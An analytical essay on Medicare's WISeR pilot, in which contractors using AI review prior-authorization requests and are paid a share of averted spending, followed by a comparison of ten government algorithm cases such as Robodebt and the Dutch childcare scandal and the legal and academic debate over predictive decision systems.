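A doctor can send a request to the company directly or through the regional contractor that pays Medicare's bills. The company should normally answer within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). An approval lasts 120 days.

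Software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review the request before the company denies it. Humata's slides describe AI that summarises the patient's file, recommends a decision and points the clinician to the criteria the request did not meet. Humata aimed to cut the clinician's review time by more than half. This may spare clinicians from searching through files, but it also means they start their review from the software's grounds for denial.

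After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a specialist at the company. Nobody can appeal the denial itself. The doctor must first treat the patient anyway and bill Medicare, which will deny the claim. She or the patient can then appeal that decision through Medicare's ordinary process. Before the treatment, she has to warn the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay, and this warning usually leaves the patient responsible for the bill.

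Doctors may also skip the request, treat the patient and send in a claim. The regional contractor then holds the claim while the company asks for medical records, which the doctor has 45 days to supply. The contractor pays or denies the claim based on the company's decision, according to a passage of the Senate record reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026).

### The payment rule

A company earns nothing for approving a request. For each denial that stands, CMS pays it:

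benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months when a patient had the treatment. It includes most other items billed for the same day but leaves out the patient's share of the cost.

The discount removes savings that Medicare would probably have made without the company. If the regional contractors denied 3 percent of claims for a treatment as medically unnecessary in 2025, CMS takes 3 percent off the benchmark.

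The 25 percent rate is the same for every treatment and state. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, put the companies' share at up to 20 percent. CMS had changed the payment terms in December 2025, which may explain the difference.

The quality multiplier depends on how accurate and prompt the company's decisions are. A company gets its full payment if it earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent of the payment if it earns between 60 and 84 percent of the points, and 90 percent if it earns fewer.

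CMS pays the company only once for the same patient, treatment and doctor within 120 days, even if the doctor resubmits several times. It pays nothing if the company approves a resubmission within that period, and it takes the payment back if an appeal later succeeds. CMS's short public explanation, *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, simplifies this to a single payment per patient for each treatment, but a new request after 120 days, or one from a different doctor, can earn the company another payment.

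This is a contingency fee, and it falls between the two kinds in the invented city, where the vendor could earn a share of every allowance stopped or only of confirmed overpayments. CMS counts a denial as a saving unless somebody overturns it. Its audits check whether a company's decisions follow Medicare's rules, but nobody has to confirm that each patient did not need the treatment. The formula also does not subtract the cost of any care the patient gets instead. If a company denies a patient an injection and the patient later needs surgery, Medicare may spend more, but the company still keeps its fee.

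### When a wrongful denial pays

Suppose the discount is 3 percent, and a company with a full quality score receives a request that meets every Medicare rule. The company could let its software approve the request and earn nothing. To deny it, the company must spend $40 on a clinician's review. If the doctor contests the denial, the company spends another $60, loses the case and receives no payment.

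| Benchmark for the treatment | Payment if the denial stands | A wrongful denial is profitable if doctors contest fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $48.50 | 8% of them |
| $1,000 | $242.50 | 67% of them |
| $20,000 | $4,850 | 98% of them |

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* argues that companies have a reason to get the first decision right because they bear the cost of every resubmission. The table suggests that this incentive works for cheap treatments but hardly at all for expensive ones, since a second review costs about the same whatever the treatment's price. If an appeal succeeds, the company loses its fee but pays no fine.

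Doctors have more reason to fight a denial when the procedure is expensive, or when they have already treated the patient and are waiting for payment. Wrongful denials are most likely to stand when the doctor asked for approval before treatment, because the patient may give up before there is a bill to dispute.

The quality multiplier is a stronger deterrent because it applies to everything the company earns that quarter. Suppose a company makes 10,000 correct denials of $1,000 treatments, which are worth $2.425 million to it. It also makes 1,000 wrongful denials, which bring in about $112,000 after costs if doctors contest 30 percent of them. If these push the company's score just below 85, it loses 5 percent of all its fees, or about $130,000, for a net loss of about $18,000 on the wrongful denials.

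With 2,000 wrongful denials, however, the company gains about $224,000 and loses $138,000, leaving it $85,000 better off. More mistakes do not increase the percentage it loses until the score falls below 60.

CMS can withhold payments, demand a corrective plan or remove a company from the pilot. The threat of removal probably outweighs a 5 or 10 percent cut, but only if the agency is willing to carry it out. The costs in these examples are invented, and there is no evidence that any of the six companies has made such a calculation.

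CMS has also tried to spare careful doctors from review. A company must exempt those who make at least ten requests in an assessment period and get 90 percent of them approved. It can set a lower threshold but not a higher one. The company cannot earn fees from exempt doctors, and its own decisions determine who reaches 90 percent, so it has some reason to keep doctors from qualifying. But it also has a reason to exempt them, because reviewing requests that nearly always qualify costs money and brings in little.

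### The records released to EFF

EFF sued CMS for documents in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarizes them. Two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. The summary does not give the other companies' denial rates.

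EFF thinks the figures support reports of unusually high denial rates. That is plausible for Virtix, but a high rate could mean that Virtix was too strict or that doctors in Washington had been ordering a lot of treatment outside Medicare's rules. An independent review of a random sample of Virtix's denials could show which explanation is right.

The delays are easier to judge, because the companies had a deadline. Many requests took longer than three days, and one went unanswered for 83. CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March, according to Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article on letters that became public in October:

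| Company | What CMS complained about | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer | Online portal still not working after a month's extension | None released |
| Zyter | Had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said reviews were unaffected |
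| Virtix | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None released |

In its public defense, *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, Virtix Health reports that its average decision time fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. That was around the time of CMS's letter, when the agency still had doubts about the substance of the company's decisions.

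Virtix also says that it usually denies a request because the paperwork does not yet show that the patient meets Medicare's criteria, and that the doctor can send more. This is a fair reason to ask for another document, but a missing note about earlier treatment does not prove that the patient can do without an injection. If the doctor gives up, the company can collect the same fee as it would for stopping an unnecessary procedure.

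Patients waited longer for care. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. The survey appears in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the pilot, and the hospitals lose income when it blocks or delays a procedure. But the agency's own letters make the hospitals' account believable. Doctors and patients elsewhere also described the pilot as "horrendous" in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

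### Six companies under the same rule

The six companies behaved differently under the same payment rule, so the rule alone did not determine their behavior. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. It called this "the only path available" because CMS would not postpone the start.

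A company trying to profit from denials would not approve everything. Yet doctors in Ohio complained of long waits. One had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that goes on a Medicare claim, and another had watched three patients with spinal fractures cry while they waited for an answer. The delays seem to come from design defects that a rushed launch made worse. Innovaccer was still building and testing some features in April.

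The payment rule may have contributed indirectly to the delays. A company pays to handle every request and earns nothing from an approval, so apart from its quality score, it has little financial reason to hire the staff needed to approve requests quickly.

Virtix worked under the same rule as Innovaccer but ended up at the other extreme, so something besides the rule must account for the difference. Washington's doctors may have sent poorer paperwork, or Virtix may have read Medicare's criteria more strictly. Its managers may also have responded more eagerly to the fee.

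The payment rule could still be pushing all six companies towards denial from different starting points. Comparing them with one another cannot show this, because the rule applies to them all. A better comparison would be with the regional contractors, which already review some similar hospital procedures and whose pay covers the cost of their reviews. If the companies denied equally well-documented requests much more often than the contractors did, the fee would be a likely reason.

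CMS could also compare how often each company wrongly denies expensive and inexpensive treatments, using data that its audits should provide. A company earns a hundred times as much for denying a $20,000 treatment as for denying a $200 one, although it applies Medicare's criteria to both. If wrongful denials were much more common among expensive treatments, that would suggest that the fees were influencing decisions.

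### The JAMA study

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country from 2024 through the first half of 2026. Patients in the pilot states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other covered treatments than expected from trends elsewhere, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

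The researchers also checked treatments that CMS had planned to cover but never did. Something unrelated to the pilot, such as a shortage of surgeons, might have reduced those as well. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), a physician's commentary, gives the changes before any adjustment:

| Treatments | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
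| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other covered treatments | −22% | −4% |
| Planned but never covered | −2% | +5% |

The changes in the last row were not statistically significant, and Levin-Scherz takes this as a sign that prior authorization caused the drop in the other two. He is probably right, but even in these treatments the pilot states ended up about 7 percent below the others. CMS dropped only a few rarely used treatments from its plan, so this gap may be chance. If it is real, a similar part of the other declines may not have been caused by the pilot.

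The effect on Medicare patients may be larger than the overall figures show. Levin-Scherz notes that the counts include patients with other insurance, whom the pilot does not cover. If half of the injections normally went to patients in original Medicare and nobody else's care changed, a 15 percent drop overall would mean a 30 percent drop among those patients.

The declines were largest in the first three months and smaller in the next three. Earlier research on prior authorization also found that the savings sometimes faded, according to *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport*. Barnett suggests, based on the early results, that doctors may have learned what paperwork the companies wanted. He warns that the extra work might eventually bring "relatively little change in who gets care". Some patients may also have postponed treatment until the backlogs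 cleared in the spring, in which case part of the first drop was delay rather than saving.

Some of the fall in treatment probably came from doctors who stopped ordering injections to avoid the paperwork, rather than from denials. That saves Medicare money but earns the companies nothing, since they can collect a fee only when a doctor makes a request or sends a claim.

Neprash said the key question they could not yet answer was whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The 15 percent drop does not show which, because it could result from stopping only useless injections or only useful ones. Researchers would need to follow the patients who went without to see whether more of them ended up in surgery, in emergency rooms or on stronger painkillers than similar patients in other states. CMS said before the launch that it might track such outcomes.

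### The agency's case

Original Medicare pays doctors for each treatment, so they have their own financial reason to do too much. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites a very broad estimate that a quarter of US health spending is waste. It puts original Medicare's spending on low-value services at between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022, well under 1 percent of Medicare spending.

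Preventing harm to patients is a better argument for the reviews. An unnecessary operation can cause pain, bleeding or infection, and CMS says some providers give patients expensive skin substitutes or implanted stimulators that don't help them. Stopping these treatments would be good for patients even if it saved no money.

The agency also has evidence that prior authorization can work. When Medicare began requiring it for regular, non-emergency ambulance rides, an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. After Medicare introduced it for a group of hospital procedures, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023.

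These results support prior authorization, but not paying reviewers a share of the savings from denials. Medicare's usual reviewers are not paid this way, and CMS described the arrangement as a "novel payment approach" to be tested. CMS could have tested the new software while paying reviewers the usual way. Because it changed both at once in the same states, it is hard to tell which change is responsible for any effects.

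The agency chose the incentive openly and stated its purpose. It responds to the objection by saying that the companies must apply Medicare's existing rules and that it will penalise them for inappropriate denials. Whether that is enough depends on how well the audits work, and no published results yet show how many denials were wrong.

### Congress and the pilot's future

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the companies. It found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect. That finding concerns procedure and does not establish that the payment rule is unlawful or that the denials were wrong.

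Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, then proposed a resolution to repeal the pilot. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking it up. The vote followed party lines, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). But some Republicans also oppose the pilot. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or anything similar in original Medicare.

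That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. The law expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents can try again to stop the pilot in the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and a House Democratic task force has already recommended ending the programme.

If the pilot continues, CMS may add more treatments, companies and states. An internal plan from June 2025 lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions, according to EFF. A three-day wait would matter much more for these than for most treatments now on the list.

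### What is known about patients' incomes

Nothing so far shows that poor patients lose more under the pilot than others do. Original Medicare, like Medicare Advantage, is open to people of every income, and CMS chose the treatments in the pilot based on their cost and risk of misuse. There seem to be no published figures on the incomes of the patients whose requests the companies denied, and the JAMA study's main results do not separate rich patients from poor ones.

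In its guide, CMS tells companies to dismiss a request if the patient "has a Medicare Advantage Plan or Medicaid". It is unclear whether this excludes everyone who has both Medicare and Medicaid, or only cases in which Medicaid is paying. If it excludes everyone with both, the pilot leaves out most of the poorest Medicare patients.

Among patients subject to these reviews, the appeals process favours those with money. A retired lawyer whose request is refused can accept responsibility for the bill, have the procedure and appeal afterwards. Someone just above the Medicaid limit may be unable to risk owing that bill. She can only hope that her doctor keeps resubmitting the request or treats her without assurance of payment. If the doctor does neither, she goes without the procedure, there is no claim to appeal, and the company keeps its fee.

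Bair (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that prior authorization can create inequities that are "hard to see and harder to reverse". If poorer patients appeal less often, that inequity would be hard to see, because a reversal rate counts only the people who appealed. CMS could look for it by comparing how often patients in richer and poorer neighbourhoods get the treatment after a first denial.

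## How the ten cases compare, and how intent is told from bias

Medicare has published how it pays its reviewers, but not how poor the affected patients are. The other cases are also missing information, so some cells in the two tables below show only that something is disputed or unknown. The fraud scores in Amsterdam and Britain share a row.

| Case | Who gained money, and how | Stated aim | Direction of the errors |
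|---|---|---|---|
| Foster children's benefits | States kept the benefits; contractors earned fees | Find unclaimed benefits and help fund foster care | The loss came mostly from the rule, not from errors |
| Michigan's MiDAS | The agency's penalty account, which later also paid for job training | Catch benefit fraud | Towards findings of fraud |
| Robodebt | The Australian budget, through debts collected | Recover overpayments and save money | Mostly towards debts that were too high |
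| Dutch childcare benefit | The benefits office had to earn back €25 million a year | Stop fraud and mistaken claims | Against parents |
| Amsterdam and Britain | Amsterdam only forecast savings; Britain's score saved under £5 million in three years | Catch wrong claims early | Both flagged honest people, in some groups more than others |
| Allegheny County | No clear gain for the county | Choose which reports to investigate | Disputed; families with public records may score too high |
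| Arkansas home care | The state kept 30 cents of each dollar it cut, if it cut the total | Share out care consistently | The known coding faults mostly lowered hours |
| Hospital cost score | Optum, from sales; hospitals, if costs fell | Find patients with complex needs | Ranked sick Black patients too low |
| nH Predict | UnitedHealth keeps what it does not spend on care | Plan patients' discharge | Unknown; patients say it cut stays short |
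| Medicare's WISeR pilot | Reviewers earn a share of the spending they avert | Stop wasteful treatment | Nobody has published a measure |

| Case | What people knew, and when | Possible fix, and what happened | Were those harmed poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster children's benefits | States always knew where the money went | Save it for the child; 41 states have stopped taking survivor benefits, a count that leaves out SSI | Many were, since SSI goes to poor families |
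| Michigan's MiDAS | A judge describes early internal warnings; auditors reported the reversals in February 2016 | Human decisions, from August 2015 | Unclear |
| Robodebt | Officials had a legal warning in November 2014 | Ask employers for pay records; averaging ended in November 2019 | Mostly |
| Dutch childcare benefit | A lawyer advised judging each case in 2009; a minister heard of huge debts in 2012 | Proportional repayment, from December 2019 | The poorest generally owed most |
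| Amsterdam and Britain | Amsterdam's pilot showed bias in 2023, Britain's analysis in February 2024 | Amsterdam stopped within months; Britain promised to retrain its model | Yes |
| Allegheny County | Eubanks raised the problem by 2018; the ACLU later measured it | Drop some public records; the county still used diagnoses in 2023 | Mostly |
| Arkansas home care | A review in May 2016 counted about 4,000 people with fewer hours | Phase in cuts and let staff adjust them; the state did neither | Yes |
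| Hospital cost score | Researchers told Optum in 2019 | Predict illness as well as cost; Optum tested this, but hospitals may not have received it | Not tested |
| nH Predict | In dispute | In dispute | Nobody has compared patients by income |
| Medicare's WISeR pilot | Medicare complained to four of the six companies by March 2026 | Pay reviewers in the usual way; Medicare has not done so | No figures |

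Financial gain and poverty do not always occur together in these cases. Denials produce income most directly at UnitedHealth and in the Medicare pilot, but both cover people of every income. Most families that Allegheny County scores are poor, yet the county gains nothing obvious from scoring them. Foster care and Robodebt come closest to combining the two, because the government's gain came directly from payments to mostly poor people.

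### Following the money and reading the files

Investigators often start with who stood to gain, because budgets and contracts are easier to obtain than admissions of intent. This approach works best for ruling out a financial motive, as in Allegheny County. It is much weaker as proof of one, because any agency that pays benefits saves money when it refuses them, whether or not it uses software.

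Intent should be judged by the gain that people expected when they chose the system. Robodebt's designers had forecast large savings, so its eventual cost to Australia does not clear them. Michigan's penalties later paid for job training, but the law did not yet allow that use when MiDAS started, so the later spending does not show why the state chose the system.

Internal papers can show what people expected and what their colleagues had told them. Without the 2014 legal advice, Robodebt's averaging could look like an arithmetical mistake. But people write papers with readers in mind. The later draft of the Robodebt proposal no longer mentioned averaging, so anyone relying on it would have misunderstood the scheme. A contractor's pitch, such as Public Consulting Group's plan for Florida's foster children, mainly shows what the contractor hoped to sell.

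Courts also decide which documents come out. UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused, but it also denied the patients' broad request for documents on compliance with generally accepted standards of medical practice. The patients may therefore learn more about what UnitedHealth wanted from the tool than about whether its denials were medically sound.

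### Errors that all cost the claimant

If every known mistake takes money from claimants, people will naturally suspect that someone intended it. Suppose an office has 1,000 claims and has paid 60 people too much, 40 too little and 900 correctly. Its software identifies all 100 wrong payments but also flags 100 of the correct ones, 50 as overpaid and 50 as underpaid.

If the office asks only for overpayments, it gets 110 names: 60 real overpayments and 50 mistakes. Acting on those mistakes would take money from people who owe nothing. The software makes just as many mistakes in the other direction, but the office never sees those, or the 40 people it has underpaid.

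The choice to look only for overpayments is some evidence of the office's priorities, though it has an innocent explanation because US federal estimates put overpayments far above underpayments. One-sided errors can also come from a formula's design. A home care formula that ignores diabetes will tend to give diabetics too few hours, regardless of who wrote it or why. A fairer check would run the software on randomly chosen claims, count the mistakes in both directions, and see whether the office corrects underpayments as readily as it collects overpayments.

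### What owners do about errors they know of

How a system's owner responds to a known error is also evidence of its intent. The most useful comparison is how quickly an office corrects mistakes that cost it money and how quickly it corrects those that save it money. The Dutch benefits office provides something close to this comparison, because its staff put extra checks, which counted towards a savings target, ahead of parents' objections.

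Delay alone is weaker evidence of intent. Allegheny County could drop some of the records used in its score with almost no loss of accuracy, according to the ACLU, and it has no obvious financial reason to keep them. Habit, pride or honest disagreement can also slow a correction.

It also matters which people knew. Nobody told the Dutch minister about a specialist's advice to compensate parents, so it would be unfair to say he ignored it, but parliament could fairly ask him why his department kept it from him.

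### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing places with and without a system can show what it changed, though not why anyone wanted it. The study of Medicare's pilot compared six states with the rest of the country. A simple before-and-after comparison is riskier because predictive tools often arrive alongside other reforms, as Liu, Raji and colleagues point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). They cite New Jersey, where pretrial detention has fallen 67 percent since the state introduced risk scores for defendants in 2017. The state was also trying to rely less on cash bail, so the scores may not account for all of the drop.

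Liu and colleagues also recommend asking what an organisation would have done without the model. Without one, the all-or-nothing rule in the Dutch benefits scandal would still have ruined many families, and biased caseworkers in Amsterdam would have done the screening.

Investigators can also repair the suspected fault and see what remains. In Arkansas, many people would have lost hours even with correct code. For the hospital score, replacing cost as the prediction target removed most of the racial gap, which suggests that predicting cost was the main cause. But the repair does not show why anyone chose cost, since a careless designer could have made the same choice as a hospital determined to control spending.

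Repairing a model by deleting an input can also make the fault look smaller than it was if other inputs carry the same information. This may have happened in the ACLU's test of Allegheny's tool.

The best way to test the effect of incentives is to keep the same tool and change the payments tied to it. Wisconsin did this unintentionally when it started using a questionnaire about foster children's needs to set foster parents' pay, and staff began pushing the scores up. Comparing insurers that hired naviHealth with those that did not would be less conclusive, because the insurers that hired it may already have been more eager to shorten stays.

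Random assignment would solve that problem. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment that randomized which caseworkers could see software's suggestions for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions, but the experiment shows that an agency can run this kind of trial. Medicare could randomly choose which reviewers earn a share of the savings and which earn a flat fee.

### Because of the harm, or in spite of it

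The main American test of discriminatory intent comes from a case about government hiring. Massachusetts gave veterans who passed its civil service exams lifelong priority over everyone else, and more than 98 percent of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who had lost out to veterans with lower scores, sued for sex discrimination.

In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled against her. It accepted that legislators must have known the law would mostly hurt women. But the majority opinion in *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* defined discriminatory purpose as acting at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," the harm to a group.

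Under this test, a judge can still infer that officials wanted to harm a group when the harm was practically inevitable, but the Court called such an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". The history of the Massachusetts law weighed against that inference, because the law had consistently offered the preference to veterans of either sex.

Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that legislators often have several purposes at once and that reliable evidence of what they privately intended is rare. He thought the state should have to prove that sex played no part when the foreseeable harm is so lopsided. He also gave weight to milder alternatives, such as extra exam points for veterans. Under his approach, the second table's columns on what officials knew and what fix they had would matter much more in court.

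The majority's test would be hard to meet in most of these cases. The Dutch managers, for example, assumed that a fifth of an agency's clients were honest and stopped their payments anyway, so they acted in spite of the harm. The Dutch regulator could find that the use of nationality was discriminatory without proving the purpose that test requires.

Foster care is harder to classify. The states wanted the children's benefits, so the children's loss was the means of raising the money, not a side effect. But the states would presumably have been just as satisfied with the same sum from another source, which suggests that the children's loss was not their goal.

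Some federal statutes go further than the Constitution and forbid unjustified unequal effects even when they are unintended. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, an employer whose test screens out many more Black applicants than white ones has had to show that the test relates to the job. Housing law has a similar rule, but a plaintiff cannot win with a statistical disparity alone. In a 2015 case about tax credits for low-income housing in Texas, the Supreme Court said that housing authorities must be given leeway to explain the valid interest behind their policies, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

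Neither approach does much to protect people who are disadvantaged because they are poor, since the statutes mostly don't cover poverty. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed a cap on welfare payments to large families in *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970) and school funding tied to local property wealth in *San Antonio School District v. Rodriguez* (1973). In both cases it asked only whether the rule had a rational basis.

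In *Rodriguez*, the majority doubted that the funding system harmed any clearly defined class of poor people, and said that judges lack the expertise to second-guess how states raise and spend money. The *Feeney* opinion cites both decisions for the view that legislatures should weigh a law's uneven effects. A claimant could therefore prove that a system takes mostly from the poor and still have no discrimination case. This helps explain why lawyers in Arkansas, Michigan and Idaho argued instead about notice, fair procedure and arbitrary decisions.

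### The argument against prediction itself

So far the comparison has assumed that each system could have been built well. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt this for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They call this approach "predictive optimization".

The definition excludes rules that officials write by hand, such as those in MiDAS, Robodebt and Arkansas. It also excludes models trained to copy officials' past judgments, which probably rules out Amsterdam's. Allegheny's tool and the hospital score fit the definition and are among the eight systems that Wang and colleagues examine closely.

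They identify seven flaws. The examples below come from the cases in the earlier sections, including some outside the definition:

| Flaw | Why it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | The person at highest risk may not be the one whom help would change | The sickest patients may not benefit most from extra nursing |
| The model predicts the wrong thing | Records rarely contain what matters | Cost stands in for need |
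| The training data do not match real use | The model learns from one group and judges another | Amsterdam trained its model on people whom officials had already chosen to investigate |
| Lives are hard to predict | Much depends on events that no record foretells | Fewer than half of Allegheny's high-risk reports led to a removal |
| Errors fall unequally | Measures of fairness conflict when groups differ | Amsterdam could not satisfy all four measures |
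| People cannot contest the result | Proper explanations and reviews use up the time that automation saves | An official checking Dutch claims could not see what had produced a score |
| People adapt to the score | Whoever supplies the answers learns what pays | Wisconsin staff raised foster children's scores |

Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws come from the method itself, so better engineering cannot remove them without also removing what makes prediction attractive. They report at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. The evidence is concrete for six of the seven flaws in Allegheny's tool but only two in the hospital score. Where they lack concrete evidence, they rely on similar systems or their own analysis.

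Wang and colleagues also say that the flaws are specific to prediction or take a distinct form in it. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because Wisconsin's staff were gaming an ordinary questionnaire. On their project website, they blame a predictive algorithm for wrongly accusing 30,000 Dutch parents of fraud, but officials' group investigations and a harsh reading of the law caused most of that harm.

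Wang and colleagues propose that developers justify a system before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to show that it does harm. They supply 27 questions for developers to answer. They would require the strongest justification when a government imposes the system, people cannot go elsewhere, the stakes are high and the decision brings a burden rather than an opportunity. A welfare fraud model meets all four conditions, unlike a score used to offer patients extra nursing.

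Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives: simpler models, published priority groups, and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They also want institutions to make the benefit less scarce, so that fewer people need ranking. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract published in 2024, they make the milder claim that its problems cause it to "fail on its own terms".

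### Replies from economists and philosophers

Some economists reply that people rank cases badly and software can do better. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimate the return on algorithms for pretrial release, medical testing, workplace inspections and college course placement. They use the formula

benefit to the people affected ÷ (government spending − government savings)

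Ludwig and colleagues assume that a release tool in New York City would prevent 1,000 jail stays a year. Each stay lasts 115 days, and preventing it would save the city about $300 a day, for a total of $34.5 million. The people released would gain about $3.2 million in liberty and earnings. Because the tool costs less than it saves, the government has no net cost, and they call the return infinite. They get the same result for the other three kinds of algorithm.

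"Infinite" here means only that the people affected benefit and the government has a net financial gain. The result depends on counting harm honestly. Robodebt's planners could have entered their forecast savings in this calculation, and only an honest estimate of the effect on benefit recipients would have exposed the problem.

Ludwig, whose research centre helped build New York's tool, and his co-authors also say they chose carefully built algorithms that match policymakers' aims. They accept that badly designed ones can be disastrous. Their examples are good evidence of what software can do, but not of what agencies usually buy.

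German employment records give a better idea of how much prediction adds. In *Empirically Understanding the Value of Prediction in Allocation*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) tried to find the 15 percent of jobseekers who would be unemployed longest, when only 10 percent could get extra support. Among 1,000 jobseekers, 150 are in that at-risk group and 100 get support. Random choice would reach 15 of those at risk, a trained model reached 42, and perfect foresight would reach 100.

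That is nearly three times as good as chance, but 58 of the 100 places still go to people outside the target group. The calculation assumes that choosing the wrong person does no harm, which is reasonable for job coaching. If the places were fraud investigations, the 58 would be innocent people. If each wrong choice did three quarters as much harm as a right choice did good, the harm would slightly outweigh the good, by 43.5 to 42. This supports the distinction Wang and colleagues draw between opportunities and burdens, but it also counts against treating all prediction with the same suspicion.

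Improving predictions may also be the wrong use of resources. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied jobseekers over 35 whose last job was missing from the records. Staff could spend an hour interviewing each of them, or use the same time to offer support to more people. The interviews would be the better choice only if they cut the prediction error for this group by at least 20 percent, which is more than the 17 percent cut that would make the group as predictable as the average jobseeker.

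Scoring individuals may sometimes be unnecessary. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which choosing individuals works better than choosing whole units, such as neighbourhoods, only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that Wang and colleagues ask the wrong question. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how someone uses power, and do not explain why that person is entitled to it. You might invest a friend's money better than she does, but that gives you no right to manage it. Wang and colleagues do say these qualities are necessary but not sufficient, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

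Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent can provide the missing entitlement, because people who need a service often cannot refuse the software that comes with it, and poor people have the fewest alternatives. They are more hopeful about democratic approval. Arkansas recipients won in state court on a similar point, but the state could have cut the same hours with a properly announced formula, so democratic approval does not protect people from a harsh rule.

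All four critics have since joined Liu as co-authors of a paper that takes a different approach. They treat a prediction as one part of a policy and ask whether the whole policy improves people's lives. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that researchers should judge the institution as well as the algorithm. He blames lasting harm on broken institutions, missing rights of explanation and appeal, and political disagreements that no formula for fairness can settle.

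Narayanan also describes how employers use automated video interviews and personality games mostly on applicants for low-paid work, such as retail and call centre jobs, and rarely on the engineers who build such tools. A fairness audit of one tool cannot detect this inequality, because it compares only the people the tool assesses. Similarly, a benefit fraud score could treat every claimant equally and still be a form of scrutiny that richer people never face.

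### The cases nobody hears about

Most of these ten cases are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often such systems do harm. Suppose governments run 1,000 systems and 50 of them cause serious harm. Reporters and lawyers uncover 40 of those 50 and also write about 10 of the 950 that don't cause serious harm. Someone judging by their coverage would think that 80 percent of systems cause serious harm, when the true share is 5 percent.

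These cases also cannot show how often savings targets lead to false debts, because a target that never caused a scandal produces no public inquiry. Wang and colleagues face the same problem. They drew 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, some of them found by searching the New York Times for "algorithm". They then picked eight of the examples for their severity and wide use.

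Recent surveys only partly fill the gap. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists 30 disputes over government benefits and records how much evidence came out and what the challengers achieved. It counts Robodebt, MiDAS, Arkansas, Idaho and the Dutch scandal as cases where challengers had full access to evidence and succeeded. In Indiana, challengers had no access and failed, but California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits even though challengers there had no such access.

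This fits the idea that evidence helps people win, but a strong case can also persuade a judge or an inquiry to open the files. Some of the labels are generous, since Arkansas had lost the data behind its care hours and Idaho still had no fair replacement for its formula nine years after the ruling. A list of disputes also leaves out systems that nobody challenged.

Independent studies of systems in daily use are still rare, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026). Researchers have studied an Austrian algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups using facts such as gender and care duties. Similar German research tested models that no office had used. *Applied and Filtered* instead audits a working public employment service, using five years of real decisions to compare groups at each stage of recruitment.

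Liu and colleagues found mixed results across several fields. One widely used hospital warning system missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advice to students raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points.

None of these works draws a random sample of the systems governments use. Researchers could start with the Dutch and British registers of algorithms, although Britain's entry for its benefit advances model leaves out the design and the training data.
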